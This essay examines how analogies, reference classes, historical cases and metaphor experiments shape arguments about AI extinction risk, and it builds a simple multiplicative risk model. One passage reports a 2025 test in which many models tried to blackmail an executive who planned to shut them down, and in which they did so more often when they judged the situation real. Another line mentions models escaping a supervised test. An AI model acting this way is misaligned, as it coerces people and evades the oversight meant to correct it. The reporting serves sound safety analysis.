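Pope's objection seems to mean that step 3 gives no support to step 5, but it doesn't affect step 2. Prehistoric people had no idea what a gene was, so they can't have wanted to spread their genes, even in the environment that shaped them. Selecting hard for one thing can therefore produce a mind that wants something else. But this too shows only that such an outcome is possible. Nobody was checking the results of natural selection, while engineers can study a model's behaviour, change what they reward and start again. Dog breeders used the same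 inheritance and selection, but they chose which dogs bred, and they produced retrievers with the traits they wanted.

Pope and Barnett prefer to compare training an AI with learning during a human lifetime, but this comparison doesn't settle the matter in favour of the optimists either. Parents who punish lying may raise an honest child, or one who has learned not to get caught, and the two behave alike as long as the parents can check. People who worry about superintelligence fear it will be like the child who learned not to get caught.

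### Is it better to extrapolate?

Barnett wanted specific arguments about AI instead of comparisons. To show how far his expectations differ from the usual images, he sketched a future in which companies deliberately shape AI systems to fill human roles, people inspect and select them, progress comes in small steps, and regulation increases dramatically. He called this a fairly simple extension of existing trends, though he said it was a picture and not an argument.

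One critic replied that Barnett had no real alternative to offer. The AI systems in dispute don't exist yet, so he was relying on his intuitions about them like everyone else. Calling an extrapolation "straightforward" assumes that the future will continue the past in the respects that matter, and he had given no detailed model to justify this. The critic called his approach "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", whereas someone who mentions a chimpanzee at least makes the comparison obvious.

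The critic is right that extrapolation rests on a comparison between later AI systems and earlier ones. But that comparison is much closer than one between AI systems and apes, because next year's model will probably share its training methods, its developers and much of its data with this year's. We can also check an extrapolation over time, and Barnett's has had mixed results so far. Regulation has increased more in Europe than in the United States, and OpenAI's models have broken out of a test that people were supposed to be supervising.

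Barnett's method extrapolates from the record of weaker systems, as does the argument from a run of safe releases. It is therefore good for predicting the next model or two, but much weaker for judging the risk of extinction, where the stakes are highest.

Others defend analogies by arguing that nobody can think without them. If you tell someone that AI runs on computer chips, she will draw on her experience of other things that run on chips, and some of it will mislead her. That may be true, but it only shows that we can't explain things without comparisons. We can still ask the speaker to write out the premises, and then check whether the conclusion follows without the analogy.

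### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start by asking how frequently something has happened in similar cases. The group of similar cases is the reference class. For AI, one might choose important new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a chance from such a record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

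(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose we count only five technologies that changed nearly everything, such as the printing press and electricity. With no extinctions in five cases, the rule gives 1/7, or about 14%. If we count a hundred major inventions, it gives about 1%, and if we count a thousand, about 0.1%. These estimates differ only because of what we chose to count, so Hubinger and a confident sceptic could each find a reference class that supports their view.

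Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because any historian alive to check the record would find no human extinction, however dangerous the past was. Lesser disasters and near misses are more informative.

Someone else might class AI with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, rather than with earlier inventions. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, usually without meaning to, so this class suggests a far greater danger. Which class AI belongs in depends on whether it will remain a tool that does what people want, and that is the point in dispute.

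Lawyers face a similar choice when they decide which existing rules apply to AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews the "dazzling range" of comparisons used in debates about regulation. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call the habit an "analogy trap". If AI is a product, the legal issue is whether it was safe when it went on sale. If it is a platform, like a social network, the issue is the rights of individual users. If it is infrastructure, inspectors test it before it goes into service. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that legislators who borrow from all these categories end up with contradictory rules, which often take effect only after developers have made the important design choices.

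Using several categories for one technology can be reasonable. American law treats Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for regulating commodity markets, and each label serves a different purpose. One proposed remedy for AI also relies on a comparison. It would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and limit their power by checks and balances. Its proponents stress that this doesn't make AI a person. The comparison usefully draws attention to power, but it could also confuse the argument about blame, because a court can fine a company and voters can dismiss a government, while an AI system has no money or office to lose. Blaming the AI may let the researchers who built it escape responsibility too easily.

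### Learning from a single case

People who draw lessons from history often have only one case to learn from. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, perhaps because each side feared retaliation, because a moral taboo grew up around the bomb, or because we were lucky. These explanations suggest different policies for AI. Someone who credits fear will want credible threats, someone who credits the taboo will want stigma, and someone who credits luck will not want to take such a risk again. We can't rerun the nuclear age without one of these causes to see whether countries would still have held back.

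It helps to compare cases that turned out differently, because a single success provides no contrast. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, some of which failed. Sharing complex technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A few cases can't prove what caused the failures, but they give anyone who hopes that American labs will share safety methods with Chinese ones a reason to ask how much a given method would reveal.

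In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that historical analogies had influenced President Johnson's decisions in 1965 to begin the sustained bombing of North Vietnam and send in large numbers of ground troops. Many historians had assumed that leaders choose such analogies afterwards, to sell decisions they have already made. Officials compared Vietnam with Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and above all with Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion. Korea gave them reason to think that intervention could succeed, but also to fear that China might enter the war, as it had in 1950, if America went too far. This helps to explain why Johnson escalated gradually when he had harsher options.

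Khong also found that officials used the comparisons badly. They tended to choose cases that looked similar on the surface and keep to them despite contrary evidence. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that South Vietnam lacked Korea's stable government and faced an insurgency more than an invading army. He thought a better comparison was France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam after its defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote Johnson a memo explaining why America in 1965 was not like France. Much like the people Barnett criticised, the war's supporters were good at finding disanalogies in the comparison they disliked.

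Vietnam is only one case, so it can't show that leaders always reason like this. But it gives us some reason to worry when officials call for a Manhattan Project for AI, because the name may affect which options they consider, not just how they describe them.

### Do metaphors change people's opinions?

Khong studied a small group of officials, while psychologists have tried to measure how a comparison affects ordinary readers. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students to read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. The students then wrote what the city should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer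 sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly suggested social reform.

In another experiment, with 253 adults, the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was almost as large. Very few people thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics instead. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found that the metaphor had an effect only when it described crime. Asking people to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading made no difference.

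Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect in any of four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version of the text that called crime a "problem". Three of the experiments had about 250 people each and could have missed a weak effect, so they ran the fourth with 1,026. In the two experiments that asked for people's opinions beforehand, reading about crime made them favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

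Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the answers differently. In 2011 people had regarded neighbourhood watch schemes as a kind of enforcement, but by 2014 they saw them as closer to social reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer and combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0% chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus". Under the old classification, the effect had run in the opposite direction. Independent ratings supported the change, but a result that depends on the classification of one answer isn't very strong evidence. The psychologists therefore ran a cleaner test with 521 people, who had to choose between more street patrols and better education.

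| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphors | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2014, largest replication | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| 2015, two options only | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 |

(The 2014 row uses people's first choices, under the old classification, and its total includes those who read the neutral version.)

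The effect in 2015 was statistically significant but only about half as strong as in 2011. The effect size, measured by Cohen's *w*, was 0.09, where 0.1 counts as small, while the 2011 figures work out at about 0.17. In 2011 the two psychologists had reported that a metaphor could divide people more than party politics did. In the 2015 test, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, while the groups given different metaphors differed by 8.

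Other evidence suggests a real but modest effect. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) reproduced the main result of 2011. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined many studies and found that metaphors shifted political attitudes, and that whole metaphorical ideas had more effect than single words. The second finding is relevant to AI because a story about a plane with a 10% chance of crashing is much more than a single word.

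Researchers have begun to run such experiments on AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think" and make decisions, and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the two wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other.

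Another 97 people read texts that warned of catastrophe, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result about safety testing is less reliable, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading. Even these texts did not clearly change the fear of losing control. As in Steen's experiments, the subject matter seems to have mattered more than the figure of speech.

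A separate experiment with 2,142 Americans asked about regulation, which Hou and colleagues did not. Support for regulating AI rose among those who read about its environmental harms and fell among those who read about its environmental benefits. Here too, the researchers varied the content, not a metaphor. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is more relevant because it tested whether metaphors affect support for AI policies. In one survey of 1,557 adults, some people read either that AI amplifies society's biases or that it shreds data and tapes the pieces back together. But the researchers compared them with people who read nothing, so this comparison can't separate the metaphor's effect from that of the information around it. They also ran the surveys in 2022 and 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

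*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected Americans' own metaphors for AI. The metaphors predicted how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. However, someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason, so the metaphor isn't necessarily the cause of the distrust.

None of these experiments tested the drowning child, the taxi or the chimpanzee. They give Barnett some support because they show that people can be influenced by a comparison without noticing it. But they don't suggest that the public fears AI mainly because somebody compared it to a frightening animal.

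### Tests, models and several comparisons at once

The best alternative to an analogy is to examine the technology itself. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that we should describe AI systems by capacities they have demonstrated, because fluent language makes us see a human mind whether or not there is one. In a test of this sort, published in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. The models found out that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many of them tried to blackmail him.

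An experimenter can also change one feature of a test and run it again, which nobody can do with the Cold War. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 7% of those in which it wrote that this was probably a test. These results are much better evidence about AI than the behaviour of a chimpanzee, but they also bear out Häggström's warning that a capable model may recognise a test.

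To draw conclusions about future AI systems from existing ones, we need an explicit model of how the danger would arise. With an explicit model, such as the one Roussel and colleagues built of the race between states, a critic can reject one assumption and recalculate. Analogies can still suggest what to include in the model, especially if we use several with different implications.

Here are four of the comparisons we might use to judge how likely it is that a superintelligence trained to be helpful would kill everyone.

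| Comparison | What it suggests | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another | Natural selection had no engineers to check the results |
| Golden retriever | People can select for the temperament they want | Dogs can't outwit their breeders |
| Chimpanzee | Good behaviour early on may not last | Nobody trained chimpanzees on human writing |
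| Engineered virus | Something that copies itself is hard to recall | A virus doesn't need a data centre |

They are not four rival answers to the same question. Evolution and the retriever are about whether training will produce dangerous aims. The chimpanzee is about whether we would notice them in time, and the virus about whether we could still stop the system afterwards. If all three things have to go wrong, the chance of catastrophe is

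*a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the chance that the system has dangerous aims, *b* the chance that its developers then fail to notice in time, and *c* the chance that nobody can then stop it.

As an invented example, suppose one person is persuaded by the retriever analogy and puts *a* at 5%, while another is persuaded by the evolution analogy and puts it at 50%. Both put *b* at 40% and *c* at 50%, so the first estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe and the second 10%. Because they disagree only about *a*, they can stop arguing about chimpanzees and viruses and look for evidence about what training does to a model's aims.

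They can also agree on some things even if they disagree about *a*. If better tests cut *b* from 40% to 10%, both estimates fall by three-quarters. If AI instead becomes so capable that it can usually hide its aims and resist being stopped, *b* and *c* might both rise to 90%, and their estimates would be about 4% and 40%. Both should therefore want better tests before more capable models. The formula may leave something out, such as a catastrophe caused by people who misuse an obedient AI, but a critic can add a term for it.

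Once they have an estimate, they can return to the moral analogy. Even the person who prefers the retriever comparison estimates the risk at 1%, the same risk that Häggström's taxi driver proposed to take at the bridge. She can't reject the taxi comparison by saying the danger from AI is too small. She would have to argue that AI offers people much more than five minutes saved, or that they have agreed to the risk.
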